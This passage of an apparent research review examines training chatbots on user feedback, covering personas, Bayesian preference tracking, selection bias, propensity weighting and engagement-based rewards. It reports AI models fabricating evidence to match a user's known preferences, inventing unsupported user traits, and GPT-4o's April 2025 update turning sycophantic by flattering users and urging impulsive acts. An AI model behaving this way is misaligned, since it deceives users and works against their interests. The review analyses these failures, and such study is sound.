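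Liu and colleagues used no such filter and left open whose preferences a model should follow. If GPT-4o mini's labels were right at most 61% of the time and about half of real complaints apply to everyone, fewer than a third of their training examples contained a real complaint that applies to everyone. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different data, but the shortage of such examples could explain much of the decline on WildBench. It also fits the results of Jin and colleagues, in which complaints made more difference when the judge considered each user's tastes than on general benchmarks.

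Kleine Buening and colleagues provide some evidence that selection helps. They trained Qwen3-8B by self-distillation on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, which keeps the roughly 3% of WildChat conversations that contain signs of feedback, and then on 14,000 random WildChat conversations. Two of their benchmarks, IFEval and the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, don't need an LLM judge.

| Training conversations | IFEval | MMLU-Pro | ArenaHard-v2, hard prompts |
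|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.9% | 62.5% | 14.0% |
| Random | 84.5% | 62.4% | 13.4% |
| Selected for feedback | 85.0% | 63.3% | 15.5% |

The selected conversations gave better results on all three, and a judge's preference for polished writing can't explain the gains on the first two. But the gains are only about one point, and WildFeedback selects conversations that contain feedback, whether or not that feedback applies to everyone.

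The evidence suggests that a correct complaint helps a model fix the answer it refers to, often substantially. Training a general chatbot on every message that looks like a complaint can make it worse, while training on selected conversations seems to help a little. Neither group has run a direct test, which would repeat the training of Liu and colleagues with better labels, once with all the complaints and once with only those that apply to everyone, and score the models on tasks with checkable answers.

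## How can one person's preferences be inferred from past conversations?

A user's complaint is useful evidence about that user's preferences, but training a general chatbot on it can make the chatbot worse for everyone else. Suppose 60% of users want a 900-word chili recipe and 40% want a 150-word one. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to their choices gives the long recipe a score about 0.41 higher than the short one. Training a chatbot hard enough on these scores will make it write long recipes for everyone, including the 40% who want short ones.

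Averaging can also produce an answer that suits nobody. If each user's rating of a recipe falls with the square of its distance from their ideal length, a 600-word recipe gets the highest average rating. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) describes the general problem as a systematic bias towards the majority.

Real preferences seem to be divided this way. Jin and colleagues had a language model summarise WildChat users' preferences from their messages, and counted the results for 5,000 randomly chosen users.

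| | More common preference | Less common preference | No clear preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Expert-level, 59.8% | Easy for beginners, 24.1% | 16.1% |
| Detail | Expansive, 49.9% | Concise, 36.0% | 14.1% |
| Tone | Serious and formal, 84.5% | Casual and humorous, 4.9% | 10.6% |
| Structure | Clearly structured, 77.1% | Free-form, 9.1% | 13.8% |

A chatbot that always followed the more common preference would go against at least 36% of these users on something they clearly prefer. If the four preferences were unrelated, the figure would be about 58%. However, nobody asked the users what they preferred. The language model inferred a clear preference on every dimension for more than four in five users, which is surprisingly many given how little history most WildChat addresses have.

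### Scoring answers against a persona

Jin and colleagues write a persona by giving a language model all of a user's messages and asking it for up to five key points about how that user likes the chatbot to respond. One point for the chili user might be "prefers brief answers without background".

They then use personas to train on requests that drew no reaction. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct writes 64 responses to a request, and a reward model that also sees the persona scores each one. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses become a preference pair for DPO, and the training prompt also includes the persona.

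The reward model is Athene-RM-8B, the same general-purpose model that filtered the user-guided rewrites. It was not trained on these users' data, so the persona is its only source of information about a user's tastes, and if the persona is wrong, Athene will reward the wrong answers. A reward model could instead learn from the user's own past choices. *Using Context Is Not Enough* proposes one that stores a few of a user's preference pairs in a small set of user-specific parameters, without a separate round of training, but chat logs seldom contain such pairs.

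Jin and colleagues tested this method on the same 100 users' histories as the rewrites. They used OpenAI's o3 to judge which answer fitted the user's persona better and, separately, which the user would prefer overall. The table gives the chatbot's win rates against ChatGPT's original answers.

| Training | Persona in the prompt during the test? | Fit to persona | Overall | Overall, opening requests only |
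|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama) | No | 38.2% | 32.5% | 36.3% |
| Rewards that ignore the persona | No | 52.7% | 47.9% | 50.6% |
| Rewards that ignore the persona | Yes | 54.2% | 48.4% | 50.6% |
| Persona-based rewards | No | 61.0% | 51.3% | 50.3% |
| Persona-based rewards | Yes | 62.3% | 52.5% | 54.7% |

Most of the overall improvement came from ordinary reward training. Adding personas to the rewards raised the overall win rate by another 3.4 points and the fit to the persona by 8.3. Much of that better fit may not be personal, because it appeared even when the chatbot was tested without a persona. The chatbot could have picked up the user's tastes from the conversation so far, or learned the formal, structured style that most personas specify.

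The opening requests give better evidence of real personalisation, because the chatbot has no earlier messages to learn from. Without a persona, it did no better than the chatbot whose training ignored personas. With one, it gained 4.4 points, while the other gained nothing. A stronger test would give it a different user's persona and check whether the gain disappears, but Jin and colleagues don't report one.

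The test also doesn't show whether the personas are accurate. The judge wrote its own persona with the same instructions, so a mistake that both language models tend to make would count as a success. The ten people in the human study preferred this chatbot to the original Llama 74.0% of the time, about as often as they preferred the one trained on rewrites. That study did not include the chatbot trained without personas, so it can't show how much the personas helped.

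### Keeping several explanations of the same user

A persona usually settles on one interpretation of the evidence, though a request for a shorter recipe has several. Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *HyperTrace*, keep five written hypotheses about a user and give each a weight. After every choice the user makes between answers, they update the weights with Bayes' rule:

P(h | choice) = P(choice | h) · P(h) / Σ P(choice | h′) · P(h′)

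Here P(h) is the weight of hypothesis h before the choice, and P(choice | h) is how likely the choice would be if h were true. The sum runs over all the hypotheses, so that the new weights add up to 1. A language model scores each answer as a user who fits h would, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the scores into P(choice | h).

Suppose the chili user asks how mortgages work, sees a long answer and a short one, and picks the long one. With three hypotheses instead of five, the update could look like this:

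| Hypothesis | Weight before | Chance of picking the long answer | Product | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always wants short answers | 50% | 12% | 0.060 | 12.7% |
| Wants short recipes but detailed explanations | 30% | 73% | 0.219 | 46.7% |
| Usually wants detail | 20% | 95% | 0.191 | 40.6% |

The products add up to about 0.47, and dividing each one by that total gives its new weight. One choice has moved the leading hypothesis to last place without ruling it out, and a few more short answers would raise its weight again.

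The full system only approximates Bayes' rule. It revises the hypotheses in response to a choice and then uses the same choice to reweight them, which counts the evidence twice. The weights are therefore better used to rank hypotheses than interpreted as literal probabilities.

Shen and colleagues tested the system on 50 people from PRISM, a dataset in which participants from many countries chose between chatbots' answers. After 20 turns, it predicted 61.4% of their choices. The best alternative, which kept a persona-like list of up to ten points about the user, predicted 54.4%. The system skipped 49% of turns, such as greetings or choices where one answer was simply worse, because they contained too little evidence of a preference. When it learned from every turn instead, its accuracy fell to 50.5%.

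The method needs explicit choices between answers and can't learn directly from complaints. *UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) does use follow-up messages. For each past conversation, it measures how the model's internal representation of its answer changed after the user's feedback. A single change might reflect a factual correction or a new topic, so it averages the changes over many conversations to keep what recurs. It then adds this average to the model's internal activity when the model answers a new question.

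In a test with 40 simulated users and new topics, the best setting raised Qwen3-8B's Elo rating from 1364 to 1605, which corresponds to winning about 80% of direct comparisons. Wang and colleagues also tried averages from other users, and attribute the gain to the part specific to each user. But they built the simulated users from LinkedIn profiles, which didn't include how those people like their answers. The language models that simulated the users and judged the results had to infer these preferences from career histories.

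### Do inferred preferences carry over to new tasks?

Most tests of preference transfer use synthetic users. *ProcessPrefBench* (Yang and Liu, 2026) instead uses three months of natural dialogues from two people who did research and analysis with an AI reading tool. Each user picked out conversations in which they had revealed a lasting standard for how they wanted work done, then matched each one with a different task of their own where the standard should apply but they had not restated it. This produced 66 cases.

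Three models answered each task without any history, with the full earlier conversation, or with a preference that the model itself had inferred from that conversation. An LLM judge scored how much the preference had shaped each answer, on a scale from 0 to 2.

| | No history | Full conversation | Distilled preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.79 | 1.15 | 1.23 |
| Qwen-Max | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
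| GPT-4o | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Answers with fabricated evidence, all models | 5.8% | 10.1% | 10.4% |

On average, the relevant conversation raised the score by 0.20 and the distilled preference raised it by 0.24. Both gains are modest on a two-point scale, and the difference between them is not reliable. When the models were told to apply the distilled preference only if it was relevant, the benefit disappeared for Qwen-Max and shrank for the other two models, although the preference was relevant in every case.

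In one of the failures, a product manager asked about the market for language models, and the chatbot proposed a study of market shares that would grade its data for credibility. She replied that she cared instead about who used the models and how. All three models distilled this conversation into a preference for credible data, which was the chatbot's idea. Six weeks later she asked about a hiring platform for AI agents, and the answer based on DeepSeek's distilled preference graded sources but said little about the platform's users. The persona prompt of Jin and colleagues reduces the risk of mistaking the chatbot's ideas for the user's preferences by including only the user's messages, but it also leaves out the chatbot replies that the user was correcting.

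The fabrications often matched the user's known preferences. The same user had asked for information beyond the article she was reading. When she later asked about a software project that had 26,400 stars on its hosting site, Qwen-Max cited reports of 110,000 and 140,000 stars, neither of which appeared in its materials. It got full marks for following her preference. When a user is known to want outside evidence, a model that cannot look it up may be more likely to make it up.

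The increase in fabrication is less certain than the table suggests. In an audit of 30 answers, the judge found serious failures of some kind in 12, while one human annotator found them in four and another in three. Yang and Liu deliberately included many answers that the judge had flagged, so the audit doesn't give a general error rate, but the true rates of fabrication may well be lower than those in the table. GPT-4o showed no increase in fabrication. One of the two users was also an author of the paper. The experiment also gave the models the right conversation in advance, whereas a deployed chatbot would have to find it.

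A chatbot may recall a user's preference but fail to act on it. In *Know It, Act on It*, Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) planted 1,000 preferences in the histories of 50 synthetic users. They asked 16 systems about each preference directly, and separately gave the systems a task in which that preference should matter. In one example, the chatbot polishes an email that mentions the user's peanut allergy. It recalls the allergy when asked, but still recommends pad thai with crushed peanuts.

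The best system acted on about two-thirds of the preferences it remembered. The best recall was 99.5% for preferences that users stated outright, but 56.1% for those they mentioned only in passing. Users of a deployed chatbot often reveal preferences in passing, so tests with stated preferences probably make personalisation look easier than it is.

Applying a preference to a new subject is even harder. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots could infer related preferences for 100 synthetic users. For example, someone who insists on cruelty-free, eco-friendly cosmetics may also want eco-friendly cleaning products. The chatbots did worse on these inferred preferences than on the original ones, though a one-sentence reminder to consider the user's past preferences helped.

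### Preferences that depend on the task or change over time

Some WildChat users wanted step-by-step reasoning in mathematics but quick takeaways in everyday advice. A persona that records only "likes detail" will be wrong when such a user asks for everyday advice. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) therefore treats personalisation as deciding, for each request, whether the chatbot should apply or suppress each stored preference.

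A chatbot can also do harm by applying the right preference with the wrong weight. In an example from *PersEvalBench* (2026), a user with severe social anxiety needs private one-on-one appointments and once said she prefers female practitioners "if possible". If she urgently needs a dermatologist, a chatbot that searches mainly by gender is treating a mild preference as a requirement.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, tested an AI assistant with four simulated users based on television characters. Each user had 14 preferences for the assistant to learn over 99 sessions representing four months, such as how much to explain and when to ask permission. Some preferences differed between work and personal life, and five per user changed during the four months. Without memory, the assistant chose the right behaviour 49.6% of the time, compared with 45.2% for random guessing.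 With a file of notes that it read in full, it chose correctly 59.2% of the time.

Three systems that searched the history for relevant material stayed at about 50%. In a sample of their searches, only 7 of 334 found a preference that applied, compared with 60 of 111 for the notes. These systems search for text that resembles the current request, so they probably find earlier conversations on the same subject. When a user asks about mortgages, for example, they won't find that user's earlier complaint about a long recipe.

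The notes helped the assistant follow changes. It chose correctly both before and after a change in 25.4% of cases, up from 11.2% without memory. But the notes made it worse at separating work from personal life. When the two called for different behaviour, it got both right in 14.4% of cases, down from 21.8%, because it often carried a preference from one into the other. HyperTrace reduces this problem by labelling each hypothesis with the topics it applies to. When Shen and colleagues removed the labels, HyperTrace's accuracy on PRISM fell from 61.4% to 55.7%.

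Even an assistant with a perfect record of a user's preferences may not follow them. When Li and colleagues told the assistant the user's current preference, it almost always selected the right setting. But for five difficult settings, including terse answers, only 60% of its replies were satisfactory even after it had selected correctly.

### Traits inferred from too little evidence

A language model asked to describe a user will usually write something, even if it knows little about them. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 synthetic users and asked the models to do tasks such as choosing a gift or writing a dating profile. A judge then checked every claim the models made about the users. For each model, between 35% and 49% of the claims were stereotypes or had no basis in the three facts.

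The rate varied widely by task, from 27% for choosing a gift to 59% for describing the user's apartment. Nobody can describe an apartment from a person's job and two hobbies without inventing details, so these figures overstate how often a model would err when only summarising preferences. Personas could still contain invented details, because Jin and colleagues trained on users with as few as three conversations and prompted the model for up to five points without requiring evidence for each.

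Asking a model to check its own claims helps only partly. Sun and colleagues found that a model's self-assessment could help identify its less reliable claims, but the models that reported the fewest unsupported claims tended to have the most. This tendency is uncertain because it is based on only 12 models.

Unsupported traits may also build up. In a small pilot, models updated a user profile over eight rounds of conversation, and most added 5 to 15 inferred traits per round. The five models that accumulated traits fastest removed between 0.4% and 5% of their earlier inferences. The pilot had only two synthetic users. The models were also instructed to preserve what they had already recorded, and a prompt to delete doubtful traits might have produced much shorter profiles.

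## Which users and responses are missing from the feedback, and can this be corrected?

A persona, like a reward model, can only reflect what people did in recorded conversations. The recorded reactions leave out people who don't use the chatbot and users who never react. They include few reactions to some kinds of response, and none to responses the chatbot never gave. This causes selection bias, because the reactions are not a fair sample of all users, prompts and responses. Developers can correct part of this bias by giving rare reactions more weight, but to do so they need to know how often satisfied users react, which a log doesn't show.

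### People who aren't in the logs

WildChat's site did not require an account. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) traced the dataset's first full version to 204,736 IP addresses. About 22% of them were in the United States, 16% in Russia, 10% in China and 5% in Hong Kong. Russia, China and Hong Kong probably rank so high because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT there. English accounts for 53% of the exchanges, compared with 78% in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

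Zhao and colleagues think most WildChat users had some connection to the IT industry, since the chatbot was hosted on Hugging Face and people had shared the link on Reddit. They also suspect anonymity attracted people who wanted to discuss things they would avoid on a site that required registration. OpenAI's moderation filter flagged 6.1% of user messages in WildChat, compared with 3.1% in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 0.2% in ShareGPT, a collection of shared ChatGPT conversations. Most of the flagged messages in WildChat were sexual. Complaints about refused sexual requests are therefore probably more common in WildChat than in the logs of a chatbot that people use under their own names.

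Hicke and Tomlinson had a language model sort conversations by subject, which allows a comparison with Bing Copilot.

| Share of conversations | Copilot, users active 1–10 days | Copilot, users active 26 days or more | WildChat, users active 1–10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Programming | 5.1% | 8.9% | 14.5% |
| Entertainment | 4.8% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
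| Shopping | 1.7% | 0.9% | 0.6% |

Even WildChat's occasional users wrote fiction and code more often than Copilot's heaviest users did. Copilot is also a skewed baseline, because it is attached to a search engine and the sample covers only its English interface. Even so, a reward model built from WildChat will be trained on many reactions to short stories and very few to holiday plans.

Neither public collection records users' age, sex, education or occupation. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) instead draws on people who donated their full ChatGPT histories and described themselves. The donors came from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, none of which is among the nine places that Zhao and colleagues list for WildChat. All were active ChatGPT users reachable through Clickworker, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, so the paper warns against treating its results as estimates for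 whole countries.

With demographic data, a developer could weight each group by its share of the population, which statisticians call post-stratification. If people over 60 made up 2% of a chatbot's users and 20% of the population, each of their reactions would count ten times. However, the over-60s who use a chatbot may want different things from those who don't, and weighting can't correct for a group with nobody in the log. Logs can also exclude people who use the service. WildChat includes only people who agreed to publication, and some companies let users opt out of training.

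### Users who never react, and responses that seldom prompt a reaction

About 59% of WildChat conversations end after a single answer, so methods that learn from complaints and praise in follow-up messages ignore them. Ratings are even rarer, and unhappy users seem more willing than happy ones to give them. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite a deployed system whose estimated satisfaction rate rose from 34% to 83% after correction. The 83% comes from an earlier document that Morandi co-wrote, and since it is the corrected estimate, it isn't evidence that the correction was accurate.

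Heavy users leave the most data. Hicke and Tomlinson found that, from their earliest conversations, Copilot's heaviest users wrote more complex messages and did more professional work than other users, and that individuals changed little over time. So heavy users' reactions are a poor guide to what occasional users will want after more practice.

Feedback also depends on the kind of response. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, point out that people often copy a good factual answer into a document but seldom copy a reply from a casual conversation, however much they enjoyed it. They give examples but no measurements. Morandi and Viswanathan report that feedback rates in deployed systems differ between topics by a factor of 10 to 30, but this figure comes from the same earlier document.

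### Responses the chatbot never gave

GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote 76% of the answers in WildChat and GPT-4 wrote the other 24%. If both models always answered a request for a chili recipe with 900 words, no number of conversations would show how users react when the first answer is a 150-word recipe. A reward model will still score the short recipe, but only by extrapolating from reactions to other responses.

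A company can reduce this problem by randomly varying its deployed chatbot's responses. For example, it could send a short recipe to one user in a hundred and record that probability. Researchers who work with public logs cannot do this.

### Dividing by the propensity

A response's propensity is the probability that a user would react visibly to it, whatever they thought of it. If people copy only responses they like, the propensity to copy is the share of liked responses they copy. Suppose users like 70% of factual answers and copy 60% of the ones they like. They like 80% of casual replies but copy only 5% of the ones they like.

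| | Factual answers | Casual replies |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Liked | 700 | 800 |
| Copied | 420 | 40 |
| Copy rate | 42% | 4% |
| Propensity | 60% | 5% |
| Copy rate ÷ propensity | 70% | 80% |

A model that treats every uncopied response as disliked would score factual answers about ten times as high as casual replies. A chatbot trained on those scores might answer a friendly remark with a paragraph of facts. Dividing each copy rate by its propensity, the chance that a user copies a response they like, gives the correct share of liked responses, which is 70% for factual answers and 80% for casual replies.

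Statisticians call this inverse propensity weighting. Saito, Yaginuma and colleagues (2019), in *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback*, applied it to recommender systems, where a user clicks on an item only if they have seen it and find it relevant. The probability of a click is then θ · γ, where θ is the probability that the user saw the item and γ is the probability that it is relevant to them. If Y is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, the average of Y / θ is γ. So a model can learn relevance from clicks by minimising

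L = −(1/N) Σ [ (Y/θ) · log R + (1 − Y/θ) · log(1 − R) ]

where R is the predicted relevance and the sum runs over N pairs of users and items. Applied to the copying example, with θ as the propensity to copy, each copied factual answer gets a weight of about 1.7 and each copied casual reply a weight of 20. The copied casual reply also gets a weight of −19 in the second term, which makes sense only as part of an average over many replies.

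These large weights make the estimates unstable. In a sample of 100 casual replies, users copy four on average, which gives the correct estimate of 80%. If they copy three, the estimate is 60%, and if they copy six, it is an impossible 120%. With 1,000 responses of each kind, the standard error is about 12 percentage points for casual replies and 2.6 for factual answers, and the estimates would still rank the two kinds wrongly about one time in five. A developer would need about 23 times as many casual replies as factual answers to estimate both equally precisely.

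Small errors in the propensity also matter. If the developer assumes that users copy 6% of the casual replies they like, when the true figure is 5%, the estimate falls to 67%, below the estimate for factual answers. If the developer assumes 4%, it rises to 100%.

Saito and colleagues reduce the instability by clipping, which replaces very small propensities with a minimum value. Their method beat the alternatives they tested, especially for rare items. But clipping brings back some of the bias. With a minimum of 10%, the estimate for casual replies would be 40%, and the factual answers would be ahead again.

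Their method also requires every propensity to be above zero, so it can't fill in reactions from people who never use the chatbot or reactions to responses the chatbot never gave. The propensity must also depend only on things the log records. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) explains that if the propensity depends on unobserved variables, the problem can't be modelled unless those variables become available. For example, people may copy less on a phone than on a laptop, and many logs don't include the device.

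### How ImplicitRM estimates the propensity

A shopping site can at least record which items it displayed. A chatbot's developer has no record of whether a satisfied user was inclined to copy something. Wang, Yang and colleagues, some of whom work at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, try to learn this from the log itself. Their method, ImplicitRM, treats observed feedback as the product of preference and action:

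Y = Y* · T

Y* is 1 if the user likes the response, T is 1 if the user is inclined to act, and Y is 1 if the log contains a copy. Each response belongs to one of four groups. The last two columns show how many of the 1,000 factual answers and 1,000 casual replies would fall into each group if users' inclination to act doesn't depend on whether they like the response.

| Group | Liked | Inclined to act | Copied | Factual answers | Casual replies |
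|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | Yes | Yes | Yes | 420 | 40 |
| Positive and passive | Yes | No | No | 280 | 760 |
| Negative and active | No | Yes | No | 180 | 10 |
| Negative and passive | No | No | No | 120 | 190 |

The log identifies only the copied responses. For the rest, ImplicitRM estimates the probability of each group using two small neural networks, both of which take their input from the same frozen language model. One predicts p, the probability that the user likes the response, and the other predicts t, the propensity. If the user didn't copy a response, the probability that they liked it anyway is

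w = p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

and the probability that they were inclined to act is

v = t(1 − p) / (1 − pt)

With the true values of p and t, w is 79% for an uncopied casual reply and 48% for an uncopied factual answer. Before accounting for the lack of a copy, the estimates were 80% and 70%. For copied responses, w and v are both 1.

Training alternates between two steps. ImplicitRM first calculates w and v from the networks' current predictions. It then holds them fixed and adjusts the networks to reduce

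L_preference = −(1/N) Σ [ w · log p + (1 − w) · log(1 − p) ]

L_propensity = −(1/N) Σ [ v · log t + (1 − v) · log(1 − t) ]

The adjusted networks give new values of w and v for the next round. After training, the developer keeps the preference network as the reward model.

Wang, Yang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on three annotated datasets, hiding some of the labels to imitate missing feedback. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the true labels that each reward model explained.

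| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive model | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.055 | 0.148 | 0.591 |
| Best of the 15 alternatives | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.754 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

Inverse propensity weighting did badly partly because the version in this test still treated unlabelled responses as disliked. ImplicitRM had the highest R² on all three datasets, but another method, SelectMix, had a smaller average error on two of them.

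The researchers also used the reward models to train Qwen2.5-7B to refuse harmful requests. An LLM judge rated 92.6% of its answers on HarmBench, a safety benchmark, as safe after training with ImplicitRM. The figure was 83.8% with the naive model and 90.6% with the best alternative.

### Is ImplicitRM unbiased?

Wang, Yang and colleagues prove that ImplicitRM's preference loss is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the loss a developer would get from users' true preferences. The proof assumes that the group probabilities are correct. But ImplicitRM calculates these from p and t, so the proof assumes that p and t, which ImplicitRM is meant to learn, are already correct.

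The log can't separate how often users like casual replies from how often they copy the ones they like, because the copy rate depends only on the product of the two. A 4% copy rate fits equally well if users like 80% of casual replies and copy 5% of those, like 40% and copy 10%, or like 5% and copy 80%. More data would only make the 4% estimate more precise.

ImplicitRM's formulas don't resolve this. Swapping p and t also swaps w and v, and with them the two losses, so the training objective doesn't determine which network predicts preference. If the two networks started out identical, they would stay identical, and each would settle near the square root of the copy rate, at about 20% for casual replies and 65% for factual answers. The reward model would then rank them wrongly, as the naive model does.

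In practice the networks start from different random values, and ImplicitRM's good results mean that something led them towards the right solution, but the paper doesn't explain what. One possible cause is stopping training when the predictions best matched the true labels, which can't be done with a real log because it has no true labels.

The simulation also left out the problem in the copying example. Wang, Yang and colleagues made the probability of action depend only on whether the response was liked, then hid or restored positive labels at random to reach a chosen rate. By this description, a liked response was equally likely to keep its label whatever the prompt was about. When propensities are equal, even raw copy rates give the right order. If users copied half of everything they liked, the rates would be 35% for factual answers and 40% for casual replies. The experiments therefore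 support ImplicitRM's treatment of users who liked a response and did nothing, but don't test whether it can handle propensities that vary between kinds of response.

When the researchers froze the propensity network, R² on PKU-SafeRLHF fell from 0.787 to 0.646. They concluded that propensities vary between responses, but the frozen network could have done worse just because its fixed predictions were wrong.

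Machine learning researchers knew of this difficulty before chatbots. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) calls learning with an unknown propensity ill-defined, because a missing label can always mean either that the example is probably negative or that positive examples seldom get labels. One extra assumption the paper considers to make learning possible is that, for every level of propensity, some examples are certain to be positive. If a developer knew of some casual replies that everybody liked, the copy rate for those replies would be the propensity. The developer would still have to assume that people copy other casual replies they like at the same rate.

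### The same problem with thumbs

Thumbs ratings include negative reactions, but they don't solve the problem of missing feedback. Suppose 4% of answers get a thumbs-up and 6% get a thumbs-down. Users may have been satisfied with 80% of the answers, and rated 5% of those and 30% of the rest. Or they may have been satisfied with 40%, and rated 10% of answers whether or not they were satisfied. As Morandi and Viswanathan point out, the log gives two numbers, but there are three unknowns.

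They tested several corrections on 10,232 answers from UltraFeedback, about 62% of which were good according to GPT-4's scores. They then simulated users who rated bad answers up to ten times as often as good ones, and 26% of the resulting ratings were positive. Weighting by each topic's feedback rate raised the estimate only to 38%, because it corrects for differences between topics but not for unhappy users' greater willingness to rate. Bayesian models with weak assumptions about users' behaviour missed the true figure by 22 to 33 percentage points.

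The best model assumed that users rate about 7% of good answers and are about 2.5 times as likely to rate bad ones. It estimated that 55% of answers were good, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%. The interval contained the true figure in all 50 repetitions of the simulation. However, the simulated users also rated 7% of good answers on average, so the model's assumption was already close to correct. When Morandi and Viswanathan simulated users who rated good and bad answers on the same topic equally often, the model's estimate was off by 12.5 percentage points, while weighting by topic was off by only 0.2.

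For real services, they suggest setting these assumptions by counting thumbs and supposing that half of all answers are good. If 4% of answers get a thumbs-up and 6% get a thumbs-down, this implies that users rate 8% of good answers and 12% of bad ones. Working backwards from those rates gives 50% good answers, as it would for any other counts. The model treats the rates as loose assumptions, so differences between topics can move its estimate somewhat, but the starting rates contain no information about overall quality.

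### Data that would identify the propensity

Changing the interface is not enough to determine the propensity, because it shows only the relative change. If a larger copy button raised the copying of casual replies from 4% to 8%, the propensity must have doubled, but it could have risen from 5% to 10% or from 20% to 40%.

A developer needs to measure separately how many responses users like, and could do this by asking for ratings at random. For example, the chatbot might ask for a rating after 500 randomly chosen casual replies. If users liked 400 of them (80%), dividing the 4% copy rate by 80% would give a propensity of 5%. The developer could do the same for factual answers and use the two propensities to correct the feedback on the much larger number of responses that nobody was asked to rate. The developer would have to repeat the measurement as habits and interfaces change.

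This works only if most people answer the request. If 90% answer and 80% of those like the reply, the true share of people who like it is between 72% and 82%, whatever the others thought. If only 30% answer, it could be anywhere from 24% to 94%. A developer could raise the response rate by making the request shorter or paying people to answer it. However, people who know they will have to give a rating may read more critically than usual.

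Morandi and Viswanathan suggest checking a correction against a small set of answers whose quality people have judged. Paid annotators would judge nearly every answer in the set, so few judgements would be missing. But annotators can't reliably tell whether a particular user enjoyed a casual reply, and casual replies have the fewest reactions in the log.

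## What happens when a chatbot is trained to win users' approval?

Even if every user rated every response, feedback would still be an unsafe training target, because a chatbot trained on the ratings would learn whatever earned good ones, including flattery. Several companies have reported the results of training chatbots on users' approval or continued use. The measure they chose usually rose, but often partly for reasons they hadn't intended.

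### Chai's longer conversations

Chai is an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) tested reward models that learned from what Chai's users did after a response. The chatbot was a version of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, fine-tuned on novels because ordinary dialogue data had made it bland. It wrote four responses to each message, and the app sent the one the reward model scored highest.

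Irvine and colleagues compared three reward models in an A/B test, which randomly assigned live users to different versions of the chatbot. The first model predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, the second whether the user would accept the response without pressing the button for a new one, and the third whether both would happen. The table shows the changes over 30 days, relative to the same chatbot without a reward model.

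| The reward model predicts that the user will | Conversation length | Share of responses regenerated | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the conversation | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| Not ask for a new response | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Do both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

In Chai's experiment, which assigned users at random, the reward model that lengthened conversations most increased retention least. The one that avoided rejected responses barely changed conversation length but increased retention twice as much. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) found a similar pattern, though only as a correlation, among users of Zo, an older Microsoft chatbot. The tenth of users with the longest sessions had fewer sessions than average.

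More training data made conversations even longer, and the largest reported gain was 70%. The paper seems to be an unfinished draft, with an "X" in place of some results, but the comparison in the table is complete.

Chai also asked users to rate 5% of responses from one to four stars. Users gave four stars 84% of the time, so the top rating carried little information. A reward model trained to predict four-star ratings lengthened conversations by 1.2%, within the margin of error, while one trained to predict ratings of three or more lengthened them by 9.8%. Irvine and colleagues concluded that avoiding bad responses mattered more than seeking out the best ones.

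They didn't measure whether users were better off, because they took engagement to be the purpose of a social chatbot. In joint research with OpenAI, the MIT Media Lab found that extended daily use of ChatGPT was associated with worse outcomes for users. Heavy use may not have caused those outcomes, since people who are already struggling may use a chatbot more. Still, the association makes a rise in use poor evidence of a benefit.

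### OpenAI's April 2025 update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it much more sycophantic. A sycophantic chatbot agrees with users or flatters them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that when one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admits that the update had more serious effects, including fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

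OpenAI trains ChatGPT with several reward signals, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI doesn't give the weights of the signals, but an invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a user asks whether to spend their savings on a restaurant that serves only chili.

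| | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Primary reward | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Reward for predicted approval | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Total with 80% primary, 20% approval | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Total with 60% primary, 40% approval | 0.54 | 0.62 |

The candid answer always scores higher on the primary reward. But once approval makes up more than about 29% of the total reward, the flattering answer scores higher overall, and training makes it more likely.

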